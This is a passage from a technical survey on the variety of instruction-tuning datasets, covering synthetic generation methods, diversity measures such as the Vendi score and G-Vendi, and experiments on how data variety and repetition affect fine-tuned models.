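Rewriting and generation add new instructions, so they should widen the range. How much depends on how different the new instructions are from the old ones and from each other. Many builders don't control these differences directly. Havrilla and colleagues found that many methods get their variety simply by starting from a large seed dataset.

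*Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods of generating questions from the same collection of advanced physics problems. In few-shot prompting, a model sees several examples and writes a similar problem. Self-Instruct also generates from examples, while Evol-Instruct rewrites them. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 100 questions with each method, and two models then tried to answer them.

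| Questions | GPT-4.1-mini accuracy | DeepSeek-R1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original seeds | 71.8% | 77.4% |
| Few-shot prompting | 92.0% | 93.2% |
| Self-Instruct | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Evol-Instruct | 62.0% | 70.3% |

Evol-Instruct stayed closest to its seeds, with an average embedding similarity above 0.90, compared with 0.77 for few-shot prompting. Yet it produced the hardest questions. Both generating methods produced questions easier than the seeds. A model that writes freely from examples seems to drift towards problems it can already solve. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes the same drift towards easy material.

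The gap in difficulty may be smaller than it looks. In physics, a judge model rejected 29.8% of the Evol-Instruct examples, and the solution code failed to run for another 14%. If faulty questions stayed in the test, they would have lowered accuracy without being harder. The comparison also covers only one subject. New questions could all be far from the seeds but close to each other, so distance from the seeds doesn't measure variety.

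When builders generate instructions from documents rather than from older instructions, the topics can stay varied while the wording becomes repetitive. *Self-Foveate* (Li, Lu and Zhao, 2025) compared questions that three existing methods generated from Wikipedia passages with questions that crowdworkers wrote for two standard datasets, SQuAD and HotpotQA. On SQuAD, the three methods scored 0.49 to 0.59 for variety of wording, while the human questions scored 0.70. The gap was similar on HotpotQA. But for variety of meaning, the methods roughly matched the human questions on SQuAD, and two of the three exceeded them on HotpotQA. The passages probably supplied the range of topics, while the model used the same few ways of asking about them.

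### The generator's habits

The Magpie method (2024) generates instructions without seeds or documents. The builder gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes a plausible user request and then answers it. Since the builder supplies no subject, the range of requests depends entirely on what the model tends to write.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, investigated where such requests come from. They used this kind of prompt to generate a million examples from OLMo 2, whose post-training data is public, and searched that data for the closest match to each. Many of the generated examples were near-copies of training examples with small changes, such as different options in a multiple-choice question. Another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reproduced some of its reinforcement learning problems word for word.

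A Magpie dataset can therefore inherit instructions from older datasets that its builder never downloaded. A lineage graph based on documentation would omit this link or record only the name of the generating model. Barbero and colleagues found that models reproduced some training examples much more closely than others, and that problems present in several versions seemed more likely to be reproduced. If so, an instruction that gained extra weight when datasets were merged would tend to keep it in the generated data.

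Barbero and colleagues also trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 generated examples, nearly as many as in the original dataset. On most benchmarks, it did about as well as a model trained on the original data, but it scored 50% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 66% for the other model. They suspect that the generated set had too few examples of such instructions.

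The chat format may narrow the topics further. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that chat templates, the fixed markers around each turn, make a model's output less varied in meaning and topic than simpler prompts do. That result concerns model output in general, so it is only indirect evidence about Magpie's instructions.

Even so, Magpie does well in direct comparisons of variety. *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) measures how dissimilar 10,000 instructions from each dataset are on average. Du and colleagues placed 20,000 instructions from each dataset on a two-dimensional map of meaning and measured how evenly they spread. A higher score means more variety on both scales, but scores from the two can't be compared.

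| Type of instruction | Average dissimilarity | Spread over the map |
|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations | 0.93 (WildChat) | 4.649 (LMSYS-Chat) |
| Magpie | 0.92 | 4.978 |
| Evol-Instruct | 0.88 | 5.023 (mainly from rare and difficult seeds) |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 answers | not measured | 4.366 |

Evol-Instruct is below Magpie in one column and slightly above it in the other, probably in part because of the choice of seeds. Du and colleagues warn that rewriting more data without targeting a model's weak points often gives redundant results. Neither column shows change over time, and the average dissimilarity over all pairs is a poor measure of repetition, since it would hardly change if every instruction appeared twice.

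Repetition becomes clearer when a model generates many batches in succession. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares a fixed prompt with prompts that change as the dataset grows. By the 200th batch, output from the fixed prompt formed two topic clusters, while methods with changing prompts produced 17 to 19. These counts are unstable, since one of the better methods also had only two clusters at batch 50. The paper's measure of redundancy also varied by subject, from 4% for packaging ideas to 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions.

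A filter against repetition can miss much of it. In self-play training, one model writes questions and another learns to solve them. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that an earlier system of this kind penalised similar questions only within the current batch, so the first model could repeat questions from earlier rounds. The penalty also compared only wording, so it could miss questions that were worded differently but required the same reasoning. The original Self-Instruct filter checked the entire pool, but it too measured only overlapping words.

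### Variety over fifteen rounds of rewriting

*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a long chain. Each task, which an AI agent carries out through a computer's command line, has an instruction, a starting environment, a reference solution and a hidden test. In each round, a model lengthened the solution, then revised the test and the instruction to match. The researchers ran the solution in a fresh environment and kept the task only if the solution passed the test and the instruction matched the test's requirements. Accepted tasks became the seeds for the next round. After 15 rounds, the researchers had 37,484 tasks, at a cost of about five cents each.

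| Measure | Early | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting tasks with surviving descendants, as a share of those in round 1 | 98.3% (round 2) | 60.1% |
| Typical similarity to the nearest other task | 0.223 (round 1) | 0.464 |
| Effective number of subject areas | 11.22 (starting tasks) | 11.09 |
| Typical number of commands in the solution | 40 (round 1) | 244 |
| Tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved within four attempts | 90% (round 1) | 2.5% |

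At the end, 218 starting tasks still had descendants. That is 60.1% of the 363 represented in round 1, but only 34% of the 639 the process began with. The losses after round 1 could have occurred without any preference for particular starting tasks. If each round were a random draw of about 2,500 tasks from the one before, and all 363 families began at the same size, about 60% of the families would survive to round 15 by chance.

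The steady number of subject areas is weaker evidence of variety than it appears. Li, Shi and colleagues limited how many seeds could come from one category or one parent, which helps keep the mix stable. More importantly, they gave each task the subject label of its original ancestor, so tasks from different areas would keep different labels even if they grew more alike. The smallest areas disappeared, as in the resampling example. Machine learning and virtualisation made up 0.3% and 0.2% of the starting tasks, about two tasks and one task respectively, and neither had any descendants left in round 15.

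The rise in similarity is better evidence of narrowing, but much of the rise may come from shared code, so it may overstate the effect on instructions. The measure combines the words in the instruction, the solution and the test, and the typical solution grew from 67 to 374 lines. Later solutions also kept more of their parents' text than later instructions did.

The tasks did become much harder over the same rounds. Unclear instructions don't seem to be the cause, since the share of tasks with a poor match between instruction and test fell from 32.8% to 1.2%. Keeping only tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Pro could solve in four attempts would have undone most of this gain, because 90% of the first round would have remained but only 2.5% of the last. The researchers tested the reference solution instead, so they could keep tasks that the model couldn't solve. But for supervised fine-tuning they used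 only successful attempts by other models, so the hardest tasks are probably rare in that data.

Repeated synthesis can also widen the range of instructions. *DIVE* (2026) reports that the share of available tools used in 4,000 generated tasks rose from 58.2% after one round to 92.2% after three. A solver's success rate fell from 66.8% to 41.2%. Longer tasks explain part of the wider tool use, since the average number of tool calls more than doubled. However, the number of distinct patterns of steps in the tasks also increased more than fourfold.

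*Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. The system takes the theme for each new program from outside the model, using the description file of a randomly chosen software project. The researchers also trained the generating model on outputs selected for variety, and the programs became more varied over successive rounds. When the model had to generate every theme itself, the range of themes collapsed.

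## How can the variety of an instruction set be measured?

Row counts and tests for exact duplicates miss much of the repetition in a dataset, so researchers also use measures based on meaning. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li and colleagues compared public datasets using two of these, the Vendi score and centroid distance.

Both start from embeddings, the lists of numbers that ATLAS also used to match problems. Each list defines an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, and texts with similar meanings should get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Li and colleagues used the model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which produces 4,096 numbers per text. They embedded only the instructions, so the responses did not affect the scores.

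### The Vendi score

The Vendi score adapts a measure from ecology, the effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common tree species has an effective number of ten, but the number is lower if one species dominates. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) extended this measure to items that have no species labels, only degrees of similarity.

For *n* instructions, let *K* be the *n* × *n* matrix of similarities between every pair. Dividing *K* by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1. Each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

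Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Suppose a dataset contains two unrelated instructions, A and B, each appearing twice:

```
      A  A  B  B
  A   1  1  0  0
  A   1  1  0  0
  B   0  0  1  1
  B   0  0  1  1
```

Dividing by four gives eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, so the score is exactly 2. With three copies of A and one of B, the eigenvalues are ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, the entropy is 0.562 and the score is about 1.75. Two different instructions with a similarity of 0.5 get the same score, so the score alone doesn't show whether uneven copying or partial similarity has lowered it.

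Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes a family of scores in which a number called the order sets how much rare items count. The three-to-one example scores 1.87 at order 0.5, 1.75 at the standard order of 1 and 1.6 at order 2. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (Yang, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used order 0.5 and reported scores above ten million for sets of 10,000 rows. A set can't have more different items than rows, so these scores can't be effective numbers and are useful only for ranking.

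### Centroid distance

The centroid is the average of all the embeddings in a dataset. Centroid distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each instruction and the centroid, so a higher value means the instructions are more spread out.

| Set of instructions | Vendi score | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of A | 1 | 0 |
| Three copies of A, one of B | 1.75 | 0.21 |
| Two copies of A, two of B | 2 | 0.29 |
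| 100 unrelated instructions | 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 unrelated instructions | 1,000 | 0.97 |

If all embeddings have length 1, centroid distance equals 1 − √*s*, where *s* is the average similarity over all pairs, including each instruction with itself. Centroid distance therefore adds no information to the average similarity, which hardly changes when a large set becomes more varied.

Yang and colleagues show that an average distance can miss even heavy repetition. They drew 10,000 rows at random from a pool of three instruction datasets, then built a second set of the same size by repeating only 100 instructions. The average distance between rows (1 minus their similarity) was 0.634 in both sets. By the formula above, both would have a centroid distance of about 0.40. The standard Vendi score of the repeated set, however, could not exceed 100, the number of distinct instructions in it.

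In a larger comparison, *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) also found average pairwise distance unreliable, and they advise against using it at all. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in only one respect: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how far apart the topics were. They checked whether each of 21 measures put the sets in the right order. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and the best measure, graph entropy, reached 0.88. No measure responded to just one of the three properties, so a higher Vendi score doesn't show which of them has changed.

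### Scores of eight public datasets

| Dataset | Rows | Vendi score | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 615,000 | 437.76 | 0.6271 |
| herculesv1 | 463,000 | 397.33 | 0.6121 |
| tulu-3-sft-mixture | 939,000 | 375.78 | 0.6169 |
| MegaScience | 1.2 million | 373.78 | 0.6150 |
| TextbookReasoning | 651,000 | 283.75 | 0.5598 |
| OmniThought-0528 | 301,000 | 162.52 | 0.5140 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 133.26 | 0.4970 |
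| MiroMind-M1-SFT | 719,000 | 108.89 | 0.4597 |

Li and colleagues conclude from these scores that more rows don't automatically bring more variety, and the table supports this conclusion. OpenThoughts3 has four times as many rows as OmniThought but a lower score. MegaScience is as large as OpenThoughts3 and scores nearly three times as high. Centroid distance gives almost the same ranking, except that herculesv1 falls from second to fourth.

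The scores are much weaker evidence that reuse has narrowed the datasets. MiroMind-M1-SFT is a mathematics dataset and OpenThoughts3 is for training reasoning models, while OpenHermes and Tulu 3 cover mathematics, code, science and general requests. A dataset about one subject will usually score lower than one about several, even if every instruction in it is original.

Friedman and Dieng proved a rule that shows how large this effect can be. If a dataset consists of several groups with no similarity between them, its Vendi score is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' scores, multiplied by the effective number of groups. Four unrelated subjects of equal size, each exactly as varied as MiroMind, would together score 4 × 108.89, or about 436, which is almost the score of OpenHermes. Real subjects are never completely dissimilar, so breadth would raise the score by less, but it could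 still explain much of the gap between the two datasets.

Some kinds of reuse can't explain the gap. If a builder has ten teachers answer every instruction, the Vendi score of the instructions stays the same, because each instruction's share of the dataset doesn't change. Uneven copying lowers the score, but often not by much. In the earlier merging example, dataset E contains some of its 300 instructions two or three times. If all 300 are unrelated, the score is 275, which is 8% below the 300 it would be without repeats.

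Heavy reuse can also go together with a high score. Li and colleagues' lineage graph shows 19 datasets feeding directly into OpenHermes-2.5 and 18 into Tulu 3, which has some of the deepest ancestry in the graph. Merging sources on different subjects widens a dataset even when every source is old. (A dataset that the researchers sampled from source datasets alone scored slightly higher than OpenHermes, at 452.44.)

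To isolate the effect of reuse, researchers would need to score parent datasets and their descendants for variety with the same embedding model, one subject at a time and with equal numbers of distinct instructions. For example, if the mathematics instructions in NuminaMath's descendants scored lower than those in NuminaMath, that would be much better evidence of narrowing than a gap between a mathematics dataset and a general one.

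### Limits of embedding scores

The choice of embedding model can change the results, including how datasets rank. Yang and colleagues computed average distances with embeddings from two language models. Alpaca was more varied than WizardLM with Llama-3-8B (0.605 against 0.578) but less varied with Qwen-2.5-7B (0.189 against 0.211). Su and colleagues point out that the developers of Qwen3-Embedding, the model used for the table above, optimised it for retrieving and ranking documents, not for making distances reflect differences in meaning.

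With cosine similarity, the Vendi score also can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embeddings, because the similarity matrix can't have more non-zero eigenvalues than that. The limit with Li and colleagues' embeddings is 4,096, even for a dataset of a million unrelated instructions. The eight datasets score between 3% and 11% of this limit, so it doesn't explain their low scores. But it does mean that OpenHermes's score of 438 is closer to a count of the independent directions over which its instructions are spread, rather than an estimate of how many different instructions it contains, since thousands of quite different instructions can share those directions.

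The Vendi score can fall when an item becomes less like the others. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with three points on a circle, where moving one point further from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916. This happens because two items pointing in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1, get the same score as two identical items, which is 1. The problem is probably small for instructions, whose embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, but it means that not every rise or fall in the score can be read as a change in variety.

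Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed three requirements for a measure of variety. It should rise whenever distances grow, fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and change smoothly. None of the existing measures they examined met all three, and the two they constructed take too long to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (Ban, Roh and colleagues, 2026) describes a measure that meets all three for points in ordinary Euclidean space and is quick to approximate. Each point covers the area around it, with coverage fading as distance grows, and the score is the total volume covered, so copies add nothing. For two points at distance *r*, the score is 1 + *r*/√(*r*² + 4σ²), where σ is a scale that the user chooses. Two points score 1.45 when *r* = σ and 1.71 when *r* = 2σ, so the result depends on the choice of σ.

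None of these scores measures difficulty. A set of easy quiz questions on fifty subjects could easily have a higher Vendi score than a set of research problems in algebra. For this reason, Havrilla and colleagues treat quality, diversity and complexity as separate properties of a dataset, and *OpenDataArena* rates the difficulty of instructions on its own scales.

### Counting copies and topics

Duplicate counts are simpler and need no embeddings. They also show how many rows repeat an instruction, which the Vendi score can't. But as Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out, the share of unique items is 100% for every set without exact copies, so it can't rank such sets by variety.

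Near-duplicate counts catch some rewording. A common method, MinHash, estimates what proportion of short word or character sequences two texts share. Li and colleagues used sequences of length eight and a threshold of 0.7 when they removed near-duplicates from their own dataset. The effect of such a threshold depends on text length. If the sequences consist of words, changing one number in the middle of a 20-word problem leaves 5 shared sequences out of 21, an overlap of 0.24, so both versions stay. The same change in a 100-word problem leaves an overlap of 0.84, so one version is removed. A complete paraphrase usually passes at either length. Embeddings can catch paraphrases, but researchers disagree about how similar two problems must be to count as the same.

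Variety can also be measured by labelling each instruction with a topic or skill and checking how evenly the labels are spread. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a version for mathematics in which a language model lists the reasoning skills each problem requires. Yang and colleagues instead used embeddings to sort their pool of instructions automatically into 1,000 groups. When their results are converted into effective numbers, a random sample of 10,000 rows covers about 890 groups, a sample from Alpaca about 490, and 100 repeated instructions about 90.

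Labels are easier to interpret than eigenvalues, since a person can look up which topics are missing, but the result depends on how finely someone divides the topics. Two copies of a problem get the same label, as do two very different problems on one topic. A fixed list also has no place for a subject its makers didn't expect. Alpaca wasn't in the pool that Yang and colleagues used to form the groups, so any subjects found only in Alpaca had to go into the nearest existing group.

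### NovelSum and G-Vendi

Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum to correct the faults of average distance. For each row, it adds up the distances to all other rows, giving the nearest row a weight of 1, the second nearest ½, the third ⅓ and so on. If a row has a copy, the copy is the nearest row, so it takes the largest weight and adds no distance. The set of 100 repeated instructions, which was indistinguishable from a random sample by average distance, has a NovelSum of 0.461, compared with 0.675 for the random sample.

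NovelSum also increases distances in crowded parts of the embedding space. Yang and colleagues argue that math and code problems have similar embeddings even when they differ in important ways, so a small distance there should count for more. The measure estimates crowding from a reference pool, so the same dataset can get a different score if the pool changes. The researchers also chose how strong to make the adjustment, and the scores matched their models' performance less well at other settings.

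G-Vendi, from Jung and colleagues, replaces embeddings with gradients. For each example, the gradient shows how a small language model's parameters would have to change to make the given response more likely. Two examples with similar gradients would teach the model similar things. Jung and colleagues scale each gradient to length 1, compress it to 1,024 numbers by random projection and compute the Vendi score of the results.

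They tested the difference on mathematics problems that a language model wrote from example problems and descriptions of imaginary people. One set of 100,000 came from 10,000 example problems but only 100 people, so it had varied reasoning and a narrow range of settings. The other came from 100 example problems and 10,000 people. In samples of 10,000 rows, the scores were:

| Set | Vendi score with embeddings | G-Vendi |
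|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning | 22.0 | 63.2 |
| Varied people | 24.5 | 51.9 |

The embeddings mostly reflected the settings of the problems, while the gradients reflected the reasoning. With 50,000 rows, the gap between the two embedding scores shrank to 0.4 (30.8 against 31.2), which is within the variation between runs. Both scores rose with sample size, so it is fairest to compare samples with the same number of rows.

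G-Vendi depends on responses as well as instructions because both affect the gradient. New answers from another teacher can therefore change the score even if every instruction stays the same. This makes G-Vendi useful for judging a complete training set but less suitable for testing whether reuse has narrowed the instructions.

### Variety and coverage

A dataset can be varied without resembling what people ask. A dataset of equal parts chess puzzles, Latin verse and organic chemistry would score well on most of these measures but contain little that helps someone write a cover letter. Friedman and Dieng distinguish measures like theirs, which need only the dataset, from measures of how well the dataset covers a separate reference set.

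Yang and colleagues include a coverage measure called facility location. It finds the closest match in the dataset for every instruction in a reference pool and adds up the similarities. Their results for several sets of 10,000 rows, all drawn from a reference pool of about 396,000 rows, show how far variety and coverage can diverge.

| Set | Average distance | NovelSum | Coverage of the pool (×100,000) |
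|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.634 | 0.675 | 2.99 |
| Rows most distant from all others | 0.789 | 0.687 | 2.14 |
| 50 instructions, repeated | 0.608 | 0.388 | 2.40 |
| 10 instructions, repeated | 0.589 | 0.268 | 2.08 |

The most distant rows have the highest average distance and NovelSum in the table. But they cover the pool less well than 50 ordinary instructions do, and only slightly better than 10 do, because choosing unusual rows leaves out common kinds of request.

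The pool in this test was itself training data. A test of coverage for real users would instead need a suitable sample of logged queries. Public logs such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat contain real conversations, but the people in them may ask for different things than, say, the customers of a company that sells coding software. The operator of a service could use its own logs if it protected users' privacy. It would also have to decide whether to weight requests or users equally, since weighting requests equally could let a few people running automated scripts dominate the sample.

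The researchers would then need a rule for when a training instruction covers a query. Relying on embedding similarity alone is risky, because two problems can share a setting and require different reasoning. The researchers could have people judge a sample of matched pairs and use those judgements to set the similarity threshold. They would also have to remove any logged queries that were already in the dataset, because Tulu 3 and other collections include real user requests.

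A fair comparison would also use the same number of distinct instructions from each dataset, since coverage in Yang and colleagues' experiment rose steadily from 2.08 with 10 distinct instructions to 2.97 with 5,000. The results should list common and rare kinds of request separately, because the average can be high even if a rare but important task has no examples. The trained model may still answer a query with no close match well, since it may have learned the skill in pretraining or from instructions that look quite different.

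## Does a narrower set of instructions make a worse model?

A dataset can be narrower because it has fewer distinct instructions for each kind of task, or because it leaves out some kinds of task altogether. Experiments suggest that leaving out kinds of task makes a model worse at unfamiliar problems, while having fewer instructions for each kind often does little harm. Most of this evidence comes from reasoning tests and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

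### Small models trained from scratch

The clearest result in favour of variety comes from an artificial task. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, trained small models to replace part of a string of letters. Each instruction was a rule such as "replace *ab* with *xyz*", which turns *cabbage* into *cxyzbage*. The models had the same design as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, but with only six layers and no pretraining. Every model saw a million examples in total, so a model trained on 100 rules saw 10,000 examples of each, and one trained on 100,000 rules saw ten of each.

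The researchers then tested the models on rules that weren't in the training data. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, however many examples of each training rule they had seen, while models trained on 1,000 or more always did. The change happened abruptly at around 400 rules.

The kinds of rule mattered as well as the number. In one version, every rule followed a single pattern, such as strings in which each letter appears several times in a row. Models trained on one pattern scored zero on rules with a looser pattern. Models trained on a mixture of three patterns could handle looser rules, provided the training set contained more than 500 rules.

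Zhang and colleagues also gave some rules many more examples than others. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell steeply as the distribution became more uneven, because the rarest rules hardly appeared. With 10,000 rules or more, accuracy barely changed. If real instructions work the same way, the extra copies that build up when datasets are merged should matter mainly where distinct instructions are scarce.

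The thresholds of 300 and 1,000 can't be applied to real datasets. A model without pretraining has to learn from its examples what a replacement rule is, whereas a pretrained model has already seen many examples of one. Because pretrained models can already replace text, the researchers had to give Llama-2-7B a harder task. It had to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet.

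More instructions helped Llama-2 too. Trained on few instructions, it learned only to return the sentence unchanged when the word was absent. With 9,000 instructions, removing half the examples evenly did no harm, but removing them unevenly made the model worse at new instructions.

### Adding other kinds of task

Zhang, Wang and Charton's *Only-IF* (2024) reports the string experiment again and adds tests on real instruction data. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a model pretrained on code, with some of the coding examples in the fine-tuning data replaced by general ones from Alpaca and a collection of reasoning tasks. The score is the average over two programming benchmarks and a stricter version of each.

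| Coding examples | Alpaca examples | Reasoning examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 64.2 |
| 18,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 67.1 |
| 15,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 64.5 |
| 75,000 | 0 | 0 | 66.4 |
| 72,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 68.4 |

With 2,000 Alpaca examples, the small set scored 67.1, slightly better than 75,000 coding examples. This slightly overstates the mixture's advantage, because 67.1 was the best result from five mixtures of this size. But all five beat the 20,000 coding examples, averaging 66.0. The gain almost disappeared when a quarter of the examples came from Alpaca, so a specialised model can also be trained on too much general data.

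The other test used Mistral-7B, a general model. The narrow dataset was UltraInteract, which consists mainly of multi-step problems in mathematics, code and logic. The researchers replaced half of it with one of two broad instruction datasets, Alpaca or OpenOrca.

| Training data | Overall | Instruction following | All other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
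| 10,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 Alpaca | 44.8 | 36.4 | 51.5 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract and 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |

Quadrupling the UltraInteract data to 80,000 examples did not improve instruction following on IFEval, a test of precise requests such as length limits. On the other tests, these 80,000 narrow examples did as well as the 20,000-example mixture with Alpaca, and better than the mixture with OpenOrca. More data of the same kind could therefore make up for a lack of variety in reasoning and knowledge, but not in a skill that the data hardly covered. The three datasets also differ in the quality and style of their responses, so the gains may not come from the instructions alone.

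### Variety within mathematics

Jung and colleagues controlled for quality by taking all their training data from one source. For mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote 1.5 million problems and solutions, guided by examples from GSM8K and MATH. The researchers drew subsets of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 rows from this pool, and made some of them narrow by adding only examples similar to those already chosen. They did the same for a language task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and trained more than 300 models in all.

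The mathematics models, based on Llama-3.2-1B, were tested on seven benchmarks that differed from GSM8K and MATH, including SAT and college mathematics. Among datasets of 100,000 rows, the rank correlation between variety and the average result was 0.90 when variety was measured with G-Vendi, the score based on gradients. It was 0.81 with an evenness score based on labelled reasoning skills and 0.75 with the ordinary Vendi score, which used embeddings. Some models trained on varied sets of 10,000 rows did better than models trained on less varied sets of 100,000. G-Vendi also reflects the responses, so its higher correlation isn't evidence about instructions alone.

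The researchers also trained models on the two sets from the previous section, one with varied reasoning and the other with varied imaginary people. This comparison is closer to what happens when builders reuse seeds, because the set with varied people came from only 100 seed problems. The table gives average scores on unfamiliar tests over five runs.

| Rows used for training | 10,000 seed problems | 100 seed problems |
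|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 54.8 | 38.2 |
| 50,000 | 63.5 | 42.1 |

The set from 100 seeds did much worse than the set from 10,000 seeds, even though it had five times as many rows. The imaginary people didn't make up for the missing kinds of problem. So a dataset can have 50,000 problems with different wording and still teach little more than a few solution methods.

Variety mattered less on the official test questions of GSM8K and MATH, which resemble the training data. Very low variety still hurt performance, but above a moderate level of variety, the number of rows had more effect. Havrilla and colleagues surveyed earlier work and similarly concluded that quality helps most on familiar kinds of task and variety helps most on unfamiliar ones.

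Jung and colleagues also warn that the link between variety and performance appears only when quality is carefully controlled. G-Vendi can't rank two datasets from unrelated sources.

### Several answers to each question

A dataset builder with a fixed number of teacher responses can use them to answer new questions or to collect more answers to the same ones. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared these choices by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 rows each time. With 16 answers per question, those rows cover only about 1,975 questions. The table gives results for models trained on science questions, averaged over eight tests in mathematics, code and science. The columns differ in how strictly the researchers removed duplicate questions first.

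| Answers per question | Approximate number of questions | No removal | Exact copies removed | Near-copies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,600 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 4 | 7,900 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| 16 | 1,975 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.1 |

Using one-sixteenth as many questions did no harm and may have helped slightly. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Results for code were similar. In mathematics, four answers per question did best and sixteen came second. Guha and colleagues chose sixteen for their final dataset, OpenThoughts3, because it yields more rows from the same questions. At that rate, its 1.2 million rows come from about 75,000 question entries.

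More answers per question clearly help when the questions stay the same and the number of rows grows. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers reasoning about images and text, reports an average of 50.5 on three mathematics tests with one answer per question, 52.7 with two, 52.9 with four and 55.2 with eight. Eight answers also mean eight times as many rows, so these gains combine the effects of varied answers and more data. The results support adding answers to existing questions, but they don't show whether new questions would have helped more.

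### Few sources or many?

Guha and colleagues also tested whether to take questions from a few sources or many. They ranked 27 sources of code questions by how well a model did after training on each, then combined equal shares from the best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each mix again had 31,600 rows.

| Sources of code questions | Average over all tests | Code tests only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 23.1 |
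| 2 | 41.3 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 24.2 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 21.8 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 20.8 |

The researchers concluded that quality matters more than the variety gained by mixing sources. But the experiment can't separate the two, because every added source ranked lower than those already in the mixture. The best and worst code sources differed by 17.2 points when used alone, so even a modest decline in quality could hide a benefit from variety. Scores in mathematics and science also fell when the number of sources rose from two to sixteen, although only the code questions had changed. This fits a general decline in quality better than a loss of focus on code.

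A fair test would mix sources that do equally well alone. The result is still useful to anyone choosing among public datasets, because real sources differ in quality. The questions in OpenThoughts3 come from only five sources, one for mathematics and two each for code and science, which may help explain its low Vendi score in the previous section. Yet the model trained on it averaged 55.3 over twelve reasoning tests, compared with 53.2 for the next-best model of its size with open training data.

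### Training many times on a few examples

Instead of generating new responses to old questions, a developer can train on the same dataset several times. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared this with training on more data. They fine-tuned three base models on examples with long written reasoning from OLMo 3's post-training data. Every run in the table had 51,200 training steps, with one example per step. Scores are averages over two AIME exams and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

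| Distinct examples | Times each was used | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

OLMo 3 scored more than twice as high when trained on 400 examples 128 times as when trained on 51,200 examples once. The smallest model did best with 6,400 examples and scored less than half as high with 400. The best balance between the number of examples and repetition therefore depends on the model, and too few examples can make a model worse.

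Much of the gain came from the models learning to finish their answers. After one pass through the data, they completed only 24% of answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words). After 32 passes, they completed about 89%. An unfinished answer can't be correct, so the low scores in the first row partly reflect models that hadn't learned when to stop. Developers rarely train with a single pass. OLMo 3's developers made two passes through their fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek made two or three for its R1 reasoning model. A comparison with two or three passes over the large set would be more relevant to them.

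More distinct examples did help when the number of passes over each stayed the same. In another part of the study, OLMo 3 was trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems. After sixteen passes, the average score was 26.1 with 400 solutions and 35.5 with 1,600. The second run also had four times as many training steps, so the extra examples may not explain the whole gain. With solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the score hardly changed (20.6 against 20.8).

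Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that this kind of training brings out skills the model already has more than it teaches new ones. If so, a few hundred examples could be enough to show a model how to reason at length and then give an answer. They leave the full explanation open, since the models improved even as they memorised their training examples and became worse at predicting unseen examples.

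### Keeping questions that the teacher gets wrong

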